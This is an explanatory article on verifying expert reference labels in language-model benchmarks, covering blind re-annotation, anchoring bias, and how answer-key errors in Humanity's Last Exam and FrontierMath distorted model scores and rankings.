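# Checking expert labels and error categories in language-model evaluation with a blind second annotator

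## Expert labels and what a blind second reading tests

An evaluation of a language model gives the model a set of questions or tasks and scores its responses against a standard. A calculator can supply that standard for arithmetic. For graduate physics, contract law or medical diagnosis, it usually comes from a person who knows the subject. That person's decision becomes the reference label, which is the judgement that the evaluation treats as true for an item. Examples are "The answer is 4.2 joules" and "this response contains an error". Researchers also call reference labels gold labels or ground truth. The term "ground truth" is too strong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that the true value may be unknown or contested, and that an expert's label only stands in for it.

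In many evaluations, a single expert supplies all the labels. One way to check that expert's work is blind re-annotation, in which another qualified person labels the same items without seeing the first set of labels, and the two sets are then compared. This tests whether the two annotators agree, which is a narrower question than whether the labels are right.

### Answer keys, grades and error categories

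The simplest reference is an answer key. Experts write the correct answer to each question before any model is tested, and a response counts as correct if it matches. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 hard questions across many subjects, works this way. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole benchmark. They called an answer valid if it was correct for the problem as stated, including its units, format and the equivalent forms a grader should accept. They could pass only 668 items unchanged. They repaired the question, the worked solution or the answer in another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

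Other evaluations need someone to read each response, because an answer key is not enough. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions that models had written to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists read 174 of them and judged whether the final answer was correct and where the first false step occurred. In the finished labels, 24 of the 237 solutions had a correct final answer but contained a false step, which an answer key would not have caught. Each grade applies only to the response that was read, so evaluating a new model means reading its responses too.

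An expert can also assign a faulty response an error category, which names the kind of mistake. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level physics problems, has six categories, including misreading the physical setup, choosing the wrong physical law and making a numerical mistake. *PhysMaster* (2025) has three: conceptual (the wrong physics), analytical (the right physics, badly executed) and coverage (a requested part is missing). Short definitions leave gaps, so careful researchers write a codebook, which adds boundary rules and examples. One boundary rule in *PhysMaster* is that a requested part that is present but wrong counts as a conceptual or analytical error, never a coverage error.

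### One physicist and 200 answers

Suppose a research group wants to know how well a language model does physics. It collects 200 of the model's answers to physics questions and hires one physicist to mark each answer correct or faulty. For each faulty answer, the physicist also picks one of four error categories: misread question, wrong physical law, mathematical mistake, or incomplete answer. The group then publishes the share of correct answers and a breakdown of the errors.

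The physicist is the first annotator, the expert whose labels serve as the reference. The published score includes every wrong mark, and a wrong category could lead the model's developers to work on a weakness it does not have. The label error rate, which nobody knows yet, is the share of the 200 answers whose reference label is wrong. A second annotator is another qualified reader, here another physicist, who labels some or all of the same answers.

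In this example the physicist is an author of the reference, but experts can also be examinees. A physicist could answer the same questions without help, and the resulting score would be the human baseline against which readers compare the model. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers, treats building a dataset, measuring human performance and grading model output as separate purposes. The distinction matters when two experts disagree, because an examinee who disagrees with the reference is marked wrong, while a second annotator who disagrees with the first puts the reference itself in doubt.

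If a physicist wrote the answer key and then took the test, their score would mostly measure their own consistency. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, avoids this by recruiting its baseline experts separately from the experts who created the questions. A baseline can also mislead for other reasons, such as including very few people.

### Blind re-annotation, open review and adjudication

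Papers often report that "a second expert checked the labels". This can describe procedures that provide quite different amounts of evidence, depending mainly on what the second expert could see.

| Procedure | What the person sees | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-annotation | The item and the codebook, with nothing that reveals the first label | Testing whether another expert reaches the same label |
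| Open review | The item and its existing label, often with the reasoning behind it | Finding and repairing mistakes in the reference |
| Adjudication | An item on which annotators disagree, usually with the competing labels | Deciding the final label |

*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, uses all of them. For one batch of résumé and job pairs, experts confirmed or revised proposed labels, which is open review. For its double annotation, two people judged the fit between résumé and job without seeing the source labels, and a senior reviewer resolved their disagreements.

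Open review is a sensible way to repair a reference, since reviewers like those of Humanity's Last Exam needed to see the official answer and its rationale to find the fault in them. Reviewers with little time may open only a flagged sample, made up of items that looked wrong, for instance because a strong model disagreed with the key. But the share of labels that an open reviewer leaves unchanged is poor evidence that another expert would have chosen them, because the reviewer started from the answer. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents that receive faulty data from their tools, used both kinds of reading in sequence. Its annotators submitted blind labels, and the interface locked them before showing the automatic labels and their rationales. The study relies on the blind stage and treats the later one as a supplement, because the rationales might have swayed the annotators.

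A blind second reading tests only the labels that the second annotator repeats. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested how well models extract study details from 52 scientific articles. One expert, the first author, built the reference from a written codebook and later rechecked every entry against the source text. A language model then judged whether each model's output matched the reference. To check this automatic grader, two outside annotators judged 100 pairs of output and reference without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's. They agreed with each other on 93 percent of the pairs. This agreement supports the matching rules but doesn't test the reference, because the annotators never labelled the articles, a limit the paper acknowledges.

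### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if another expert would give the same one, and valid if it is true. Harvey and colleagues take both terms from measurement theory in the social sciences and object to the habit of using agreement between annotators as a proxy for validity. Two annotators can agree because they share a misunderstanding of a concept, a false assumption, or a misreading of a vague instruction.

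A simple model shows where the gap comes from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a label into four parts:

> label = true value + item error + annotator error + momentary error

Item error occurs when a question is so hard or so badly worded that it misleads even careful experts. Annotator error comes from a person's lasting tendencies. In one illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D and fractures, and gives the same answer when asked again. Momentary error comes and goes with tiredness or distraction.

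If we code "faulty" as 1 and "correct" as 0 and subtract the second physicist's label from the first's for the same answer, the true value cancels. The item error also cancels, because both physicists read the same item. This leaves only the differences in their personal tendencies and in their momentary errors. Comparing two annotators can therefore expose a mistake peculiar to one of them, but not a mistake that the item induces in both. A self-check like the one in Tan's study is weaker still, because when one person labels an item twice, their personal tendencies cancel too and only momentary errors can show up.

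A mistake that both annotators make is a shared error. For right-or-wrong marks with one true answer, a short count relates shared errors to raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Wherever the physicists disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Wherever they share an error, both are. So

> wrong marks in total = disagreements + 2 × shared errors

If the two physicists disagree on 20 of the 200 answers, at least 20 of their 400 marks are wrong. The comparison gives only this minimum, because it doesn't reveal errors that both physicists made on the same answer. It also doesn't show how many of the 20 errors each physicist made.

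Agreement is still some evidence that a label is correct, because unrelated mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose each physicist independently mislabels 5 percent of the answers, or 10 out of 200. On average, they would disagree on 19 answers and make the same error on 0.5. Now suppose all the errors fall on 40 hard answers, and each physicist has a 25 percent chance of mislabeling each one. Each still makes 10 errors on average, but they disagree on only 15 answers and make the same error on 2.5. Agreement is higher in the second case, but so is the number of wrong labels that comparing the physicists' labels can't detect.

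Something like this may have happened in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which sorts misleading scientific citations into categories. The citations came from two sources, and annotators independently labeled a sample from each. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.763 for one source and 0.634 for the other. An expert confirmed 83.3 percent of the labels from the source with the higher agreement and all of the labels from the other. With samples of 15 and 49 citations, chance could easily account for the reversal, but it is at least a reminder that agreement between annotators and confirmation by an expert need not rise together.

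Evidence of validity has to come from outside the comparison, such as from a derivation that someone can check, a measurement, or a source that states the fact. Such evidence is often available in physics. Yeadon and colleagues worked closely through 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. They based this on the physics, not on how many experts had accepted each answer.

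### Slips, unclear codebooks and open questions

When the two physicists disagree, sometimes one of them is wrong. The first physicist might misread 3.2 × 10⁴ as 3.2 × 10³ and mark a correct answer as faulty, a slip the physicist would correct on a second look. A gap in one physicist's knowledge is harder to correct, but for practical purposes it belongs in the same group, since there is one right label and one annotator missed it.

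In other cases, both physicists label carefully but disagree because the codebook's categories overlap, and more careful reading would not resolve the disagreement. Suppose a question describes a pendulum released from 60 degrees, and the model computes the period with a formula that holds only for small swings. One physicist chooses "misread the question" because the model ignored the stated angle. The other chooses "wrong physical law" because the model used a formula outside its range. Both choices are reasonable under the definitions in *PhysElite*, which has one category for misread "stated conditions" and another for laws applied outside their valid conditions. *PhysMaster* counts both misinterpreting the problem and using the wrong physics as conceptual errors, so the two physicists would agree under its definitions.

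In their pilot, Yeadon and colleagues found that models often try an approach and drop it when it fails, and annotators could not agree on whether the failed attempt was an error. This was the largest single source of disagreement in their discussions. They decided that a model may try and discard an approach, but that a false statement made along the way is an error. Coarse rating scales can also cause disagreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, two human readers agreed on 68 percent of labels on a five-level scale, and the study treats that figure as a measure of the scale's reliability.

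A third kind of disagreement comes from the question itself. One item in the physics set involved Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. Solving it requires a maximum number of cycles, which the question does not give. The official answer assumes 10⁷. Yeadon's team judged 10⁶ equally standard, so a model that chose it would lose the point for a reason unrelated to its reasoning. Two physicists could disagree on this item and both be right. Such disagreement is common in tasks that ask for preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which over 30 percent of examples contained disagreement, and annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

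A disagreement alone does not show its cause, but the pattern of disagreements often helps. Slips are scattered across items and tend to disappear when the same person relabels the item some weeks later. Disagreements caused by an unclear codebook cluster around one boundary, such as the line between misreading and wrong law. When the question itself is open, the disagreement remains after both physicists have explained their reasoning. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend that annotators relabel some of their own items, and that the form include an option for "this item cannot be labelled". Such relabelling is very rare. They cite a count of 56 papers reporting it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research. They note that managers more often treat low agreement as carelessness and reject the annotators' work, which leaves an unclear codebook uncorrected.

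## How wrong reference labels change a model's score

A wrong reference label can lower a model's score by marking a correct answer wrong, or raise it by marking a wrong answer correct. The net effect is easiest to work out for a multiple-choice test, where each question has only a few wrong options.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose each question has *k* options, one of which is right. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, the share of questions on which it picks the right option. Let *e* be the label error rate, the share of questions on which the answer key is wrong. Assume for now that the key's errors are independent of the model's, and that both are spread evenly over the wrong options.

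The model scores a point when it and the key are both right, which happens on *a*(1 − *e*) of the questions. It also scores when it and the key are wrong in the same way. They are both wrong on (1 − *a*)*e* of the questions, and with *k* − 1 wrong options to choose from, they coincide on one in *k* − 1 of those. So

> measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* / (*k* − 1)

If the answer key is wrong on 10 percent of four-option questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores about 81.3 percent. It earns 81 points where the key is right and another 0.3 where its wrong answer happens to match the key's. A model with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 85.7 percent, so the gap between the two shrinks from 5 points to 4.3. The better model makes half as many mistakes, but the published scores show only about a quarter fewer. A perfect model would score 90 percent, and its developers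 might spend months looking for mistakes that are in the key.

Under these assumptions, random label errors shrink the gap between any two models' expected scores by the same factor, 1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1), which is 0.87 here. A model that guesses still gets 25 percent, and all other scores move towards that level. The better model keeps the higher expected score unless the key is wrong on at least three quarters of the questions.

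The physicist who marks 200 answers as correct or faulty is a case with *k* = 2, provided that wrong marks are equally common on correct and on faulty answers. Suppose 10 percent of the marks are wrong. If 180 answers are truly correct, the physicist passes 162 of them and 2 of the 20 faulty ones, so the model's score drops from 90 percent to 82. For a weaker model with only 60 correct answers, the physicist passes 54 of them and 14 of the 140 faulty ones, which raises the score from 30 percent to 34.

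When the answer is a long number or a formula, a mistake by the model almost never matches an unrelated mistake in the reference label. The second term in the formula for measured accuracy is then close to zero, so measured accuracy is close to *a*(1 − *e*).

### Errors that models share, and errors in hard questions

Label errors are often not random. A more general version of the formula drops the assumptions and simply splits the questions by whether the key is right:

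> measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *c* + *e* × *s*

Here *c* is the model's accuracy on the questions with a correct key, and *s* is how often it gives the key's wrong answer on the other questions. In the random case, *s* is tiny. It can be large if the question misleads both the expert and the model, if both learned a misconception from the same textbooks, or if the model was trained on the answer key.

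Suppose 10 percent of the answer key is wrong, and a model gets 90 percent of the correctly keyed questions right and repeats the expert's mistake on 60 percent of the others. It scores 81 + 6 = 87 percent, but its true accuracy is at most 85 percent, because it gets at most 4 of the 10 wrongly keyed questions in every 100 right. It still outscores the model from the earlier example, which has a true accuracy of 95 percent but scores 85.7 percent. The errors in the key reverse the ranking of the two models, and this can't be detected from the scores alone.

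Wrong labels can also be concentrated in the hardest questions, where experts are most likely to make mistakes. For example, a test might have 200 four-option questions, 160 easy and 40 hard. Two models each answer 156 of the easy questions correctly. The weaker model answers 24 of the hard ones correctly and the stronger answers 34, so their true scores are again 90 and 95 percent. The key has 20 errors, as before, and the table shows the effect when all of them are in one part of the test.

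| Where the 20 wrong labels are | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (true scores) | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Spread evenly | 81.3% | 85.7% | 4.3 |
| All in easy questions | 80.3% | 85.3% | 5.0 |
| All in hard questions | 85.3% | 87.0% | 1.7 |

Wrong labels on the hard questions do the most harm to the comparison, even though they lower the scores least. The two models differ only on those 40 questions, and half of their labels are now wrong. This matters more as models improve, because strong models tend to agree on the easy questions and differ only on the harder ones.

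### What happened when experts repaired Humanity's Last Exam

The verification of Humanity's Last Exam by Zhai and colleagues lets us compare real scores before and after a repair. In the first of its two stages, outside subject experts judged whether each question, official answer and worked solution was valid. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the official answers. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if they found no problem in its wording or answer. The 668 questions that passed stayed unchanged.

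The second stage covered questions that looked repairable in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models proposed more, and in-house experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced the 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 stayed uncertain, for instance because experts could not agree or because a solution needed an unusual assumption. Although the two repair teams worked separately, all of this was open review, with the official answers visible.

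One repaired question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model does both. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 1, as the theory requires.

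Zhai and colleagues ran models on the text-only questions in both versions, five times each. They report an average gain of 7 to 10 points across eight models, and of 30 to 40 points on questions where the experts had changed the wording or the answer. Their results table lists seven models:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
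|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains on the changed questions and the overall gains are consistent if the experts changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions scored. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 overall. Many of the 1,143 revisions must therefore have changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a score.

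The order of the models stayed the same, as the random-error formula predicts. The formula also predicts that removing random errors should widen the gaps between models, but the distance from first to last shrank from 20.5 points to 19.2 because some of the weaker models gained most. This narrowing comes from the changed questions, where Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original key on 20 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8 percent. If all those keys had been wrong at random, the stronger model should have matched them less often.

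Many of the original answers were probably right. Notation or formatting errors were the most common defect in the wording of the mathematics, chemistry and computer science questions, and a strong model may understand a question despite a misprint that confuses a weaker one. Some models may also have learned the published answers. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how much credit the stronger models deserved.

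Wrong answer keys also distort calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. A model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repair, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Much of the original error on these questions therefore came from the answer key.

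### Could the repair have favoured models?

Under the team's rules, repeated failure by several strong models on a question could trigger a new expert review. Experts were therefore more likely to recheck a key that differed from the models' answers than a wrong key that matched them. Suppose the 200-question test has 20 wrong keys and the models make the same mistake as the expert on 5 of them. A review of the questions where the models' answers differ from the key can correct the other 15, which raises the models' scores, but it leaves in place the 5 errors that count in their favour.

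In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 random examples from each of four datasets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. They had models label the examples, and wherever a model label differed from the original, two of the researchers labelled the example again without seeing either label, a safeguard that most label corrections lack. They found errors in 6 to 21 percent of the original labels, depending on the dataset, and model performance was up to 15 percent higher on the corrected labels. But the researchers kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so they could not find errors that the models shared with the original labels. Their error rates are therefore minimums, and their corrected scores may be too high.

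In the repair of Humanity's Last Exam, models also helped produce the new answers. The appendix contains instructions for one model to act as a "problem-repair expert", using earlier model responses, and for another to choose the best of three repairs or reject them all. In the main text, Zhai and colleagues call such output auxiliary evidence, leave the final decision to experts, and do not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer is right. These safeguards are sensible, but an expert who sees a fluent model solution to an ambiguous question may be more inclined to settle it the way models do. The answer "exactly 1" to the speculative decoding question is correct in theory, but a model trained on the standard account would probably give it too.

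After the repair, every model did better on the changed questions than on the benchmark as a whole, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5 percent on the changed questions and 43.3 percent overall. These may have been ordinary questions that looked hard only because their reference answers were wrong. A benchmark that kept questions because models failed them would collect many such questions. A more worrying explanation is that the new answers are biased towards those models tend to give. Both explanations could be true, and the gain of 30 to 40 points doesn't distinguish between them.

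The team also has a possible conflict of interest, since it belongs to Alibaba and its Qwen group and tested Qwen models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, in the lower half of the table, so there is no sign that the repair favoured Qwen. A comparison between models would not reveal a bias towards models in general. To look for that bias, experts would have to solve a random sample of the questions, including ones on which the models and the key agreed, without seeing the key or any model output.

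### FrontierMath: from 1 error in 20 to 42 percent

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its main set covers difficulty Tiers 1 to 3, which start at undergraduate level, and a smaller set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a model has less than a 1 percent chance of guessing.

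Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Other reviewers then did a second review of a random subsample and found errors needing correction in about 1 in 20 problems. The announcement does not specify whether either group saw the author's answer before trying the problem, so the second review may or may not have been blind. Epoch AI, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), put the original error estimate at 7 percent, knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems, and used 10 percent as a cautious figure.

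The true rate turned out to be several times higher. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct. A full human review followed, though Epoch AI did not specify what those reviewers saw. Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the revision corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 others from Tiers 1 to 3 and 7 from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent.

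Chance in the early subsample can't explain the difference. If 42 percent of problems are faulty, a thorough review of 20 random ones would find at most one fault about 3 times in 10,000. Epoch AI may have counted smaller faults in 2026, and the benchmark had grown by then, but the most likely reason is that the early reviewers missed most of the errors. These problems take a specialist hours or days to solve. A reviewer with less time may find the author's argument convincing and accept any mistake in it. The low rate included only the errors that a second mathematician noticed, and Epoch AI reasonably but wrongly took it for the true error rate.

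Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and rankings stayed similar. One model's results allow a rough test of the random-error formula. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38 percent on Tier 4 before the revision, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a benchmark newsletter, lists it at 82 and 59 percent on version 2.

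The revision changed or removed 43 percent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38 percent of those in Tier 4. If a model with the version 2 accuracies had scored zero on those problems, its scores on the old version would have been 47 percent in Tiers 1 to 3 and 36 percent in Tier 4. The actual scores were 3 points higher in Tiers 1 to 3 and 2 points higher in Tier 4. The problem sets differ a little and the test settings may too, so the close fit is partly luck. Even so, it suggests that most of the faults were serious enough to make a model lose the point.

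If so, no model could have scored much above 57 percent on the old Tiers 1 to 3. The best models were already close to that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists six models with scores from 36.9 to 52.4 percent, four of them within 5 points of each other. Readers could easily have mistaken these close scores for a slowdown in the progress of models' mathematical ability.

Epoch AI had drawn a similar conclusion in October 2025. It pooled all its model runs and found that 57 percent of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that further runs of the same models would not raise that figure above 70 percent. Allowing for a 10 percent error rate, about 20 percent of the problems seemed to be beyond these models. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, on top of the 32 it had already made, and the model solved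 none.

A problem can produce that result because it is too hard or because its answer key is wrong, since no number of attempts will reproduce the key's particular error. Some of the ten were very probably faulty. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 87 percent on the corrected problems. Models had improved a great deal in those eight months, so the label errors don't explain the whole difference, but they made the 2025 models look closer to their limits than they were.

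Individual corrections can favor some models even when a large revision leaves the rankings similar. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records corrections to two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. On one, the grading program had rejected right answers, and the five model versions that gained the point were all from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. On the other, the question itself was wrong. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10 percent on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. The tier has 48 private problems, each worth about 2 percentage points, so two bad labels were enough to hide a difference of up to 4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro and its competitors from other companies.

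OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of its problems, so its models may have learned the answer key, including its mistakes. Epoch AI withholds some solutions to test for this. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of those whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. In Tier 4, it solved 25 percent and 55 percent, respectively. Because these differences point in opposite directions, they give little evidence that the model memorised answers.

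Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now lists 100 percent as the best score by any model on the revised Tier 4. With the old key, that model could have scored little more than 62 percent. The perfect score is also fairly strong evidence that the new key is sound, because a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer this complex by accident. The evidence would be weaker if the reviewers took some of the corrected answers from models, since a model could then make the same mistake as the model that supplied the answer.

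## What the second annotator should and should not see

Before a blind second reading starts, the research group has to decide what to keep out of the reader's sight.

The second annotator needs the same material as the first: the question, the model's response, the codebook and the form to fill in. They should not see anyone else's judgements of the item. Whether they should see official solutions depends on what the group wants to check. If the first physicist marked the 200 answers with official solutions at hand, and the group wants to know whether another physicist would mark the answers the same way, the second physicist needs the solutions too. Any mistake in the solutions can then mislead both physicists. To test the solutions, the second physicist has to work through the questions without them.

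| What to hide | The bias it can cause | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The first label | The reader starts from it and moves too little | A pre-filled field, or a file with all the correct answers first |
| The first annotator's notes | The reader checks what the notes mention and skims the rest | Comments or highlighting left in the file |
| Which model wrote the response | The reader judges the model's reputation | File names, responses grouped by model, habits of style |
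| What other models answered | A popular answer looks right | Suggestions on the screen, or a chatbot the reader consults |
| Why the item was chosen | The reader expects a fault and finds one | A sample known to contain only disputed items |
| The hypothesis | The reader settles doubtful cases in the expected direction | The recruiting email, or a reader who is a co-author |

### The first label and the notes behind it

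People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a randomised trial led by Joann Elmore, measured this effect in 149 specialists who diagnose skin biopsies. Each read 18 biopsies and, at least a year later, read the same slides again without being told they were repeats. For a random subset, the researchers showed a colleague's real diagnosis that was either more or less severe than the specialist's first reading.

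Specialists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52 percent more likely to raise their own than those who saw none, and those who saw a milder one were 38 percent more likely to lower theirs. Some abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. The trend was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses left them "not at all influenced", so asking readers to ignore a label they can see is not enough. Hard items most need a second reading, and they may also be where a visible label influences the reader most. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, speculates in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effect was large because these biopsies are very hard to diagnose.

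Anchoring may barely change the overall agreement rate. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms two readers had examined. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests after her first screening, the second agreed an estimated 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 percent if they could not. When the first reader saw no problem, hiding the decision made no difference. Readers recall only about 5 percent of women, so total disagreement differed little, at 3.57 percent with blinding and 3.37 percent without.

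Similarly, if most of the 200 answers are correct, a visible first label could sway many of a physicist's "faulty" marks but hardly affect raw agreement. The mammogram figures should be read with some caution, because most screening centres blinded either all their second readers or none. First readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women, although they had no earlier decision to see, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

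The screening software hid the first opinion behind the word "Entered", but the paper notes still showed it. Cooper and colleagues think readers rarely had time to look. In an evaluation, building a new file for the second annotator, with new item numbers and a random order, is safer than deleting columns from the old one. Notes need particular care because they also direct attention. If the first physicist wrote "sign error in line 4", the second will look at line 4 and may miss a worse mistake in line 2.

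### The model's name and other models' answers

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, better matched a given literary style. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8 percent of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 61.5 percent when the labels were swapped, a shift of 13.7 points. Among 13 language models doing the same task, the shift was 34.3 points. However, *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with short stories, found no reliable effect of authorship labels on readers' ratings.

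Both experiments concern literary taste. A physicist checking algebra has less room for prejudice, but may still give a vague step the benefit of the doubt if they know the answer came from a famous model. Hiding the source takes almost no effort. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) did so when it asked software maintainers whether they would accept code changes, some written by people and some by AI.

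Style is harder to hide. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained classifier was 97.1 percent accurate at identifying which of five chat assistants had written a text, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Formatting was one of the clues. Human readers are unlikely to do so well, though a physicist who uses one assistant every day may recognise its style. Notes written by people can also reveal who wrote them. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews.

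Giving every response the same plain formatting removes some clues about who or what wrote it, but removing too much changes what the annotator is judging. *LLM-REVal* (2025) cut the figures, appendices and references from scientific papers to hide whether a person or a model had written them. It acknowledged that this may have made some papers, especially the human-written ones, look less complete.

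Other models' answers are riskier to show, because they can pull the reference towards the models under test. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Workers could apply any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five workers read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

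Some workers had no help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text, as a line that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted in the form. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1. The majority labels from workers without help included 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81 to 87 percent for workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on the display. The distribution of labels also changed. The label "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts without help and to 19 with text suggestions.

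The researchers then scored each model against both sets of labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines what share of the model's labels are right with what share of the right labels it finds.

| Model scored | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against labels made with that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, so the entire rise came from the changed reference. Part of it could reflect better labels, since a suggestion can remind annotators of something they overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of clues to a speaker's identity, human annotators working through large batches were usually right when they applied a label but often found only about half the cases. That estimate comes from items on which a model and the annotators tended to disagree, so it probably exaggerates the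 problem. Schroeder and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from correction and how much from anchoring, because they had no true labels to check against.

Their workers were also not experts, and the task was deliberately ambiguous. Specialists with a clearer task might resist better, but they are not immune. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7 percent of assessments they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing bad advice. The more experienced experts relied on the advice less.

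The three outside reviewers for *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark on understanding people's actions in video, could not see model predictions, automatic scores, the first annotator's identity or each other's decisions. Even with all this hidden, a reviewer may ask a chatbot about a difficult item, so the instructions should forbid this or require a record of it.

### Why the item was chosen, and what the researchers expect

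Suppose the group wants to test its error categories and sends the second physicist only the answers that the first one marked faulty. After finding errors in ten answers out of ten, the second physicist will guess how the group chose them and will keep searching the eleventh until they find an error. A sample of disputed items has a similar effect. The researchers who relabelled examples for Nahum and colleagues worked blind, but they presumably knew that the original label and the model's conflicted on every example.

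The usual remedy is to mix in other items without revealing the proportions. *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a study of the causes of emotions in dialogue, does not tell its blind annotators which part of the sample an item came from or show them any earlier labels or proposals.

Adding items to the second annotator's set can change which labels the annotator expects. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis on a five-grade scale. None of the 50 was originally labeled with the second-lowest grade, which means "uncertain". The researchers added 10 X-rays, many of them uncertain, so that the readers would not treat the task as a choice between healthy and diseased. After discussion, the readers gave the uncertain grade to 23 of the original 50. Many of those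 X-rays may really be uncertain, but the added ones may also have made the grade seem more common. The study cannot separate these effects because it had no group that read only the original 50.

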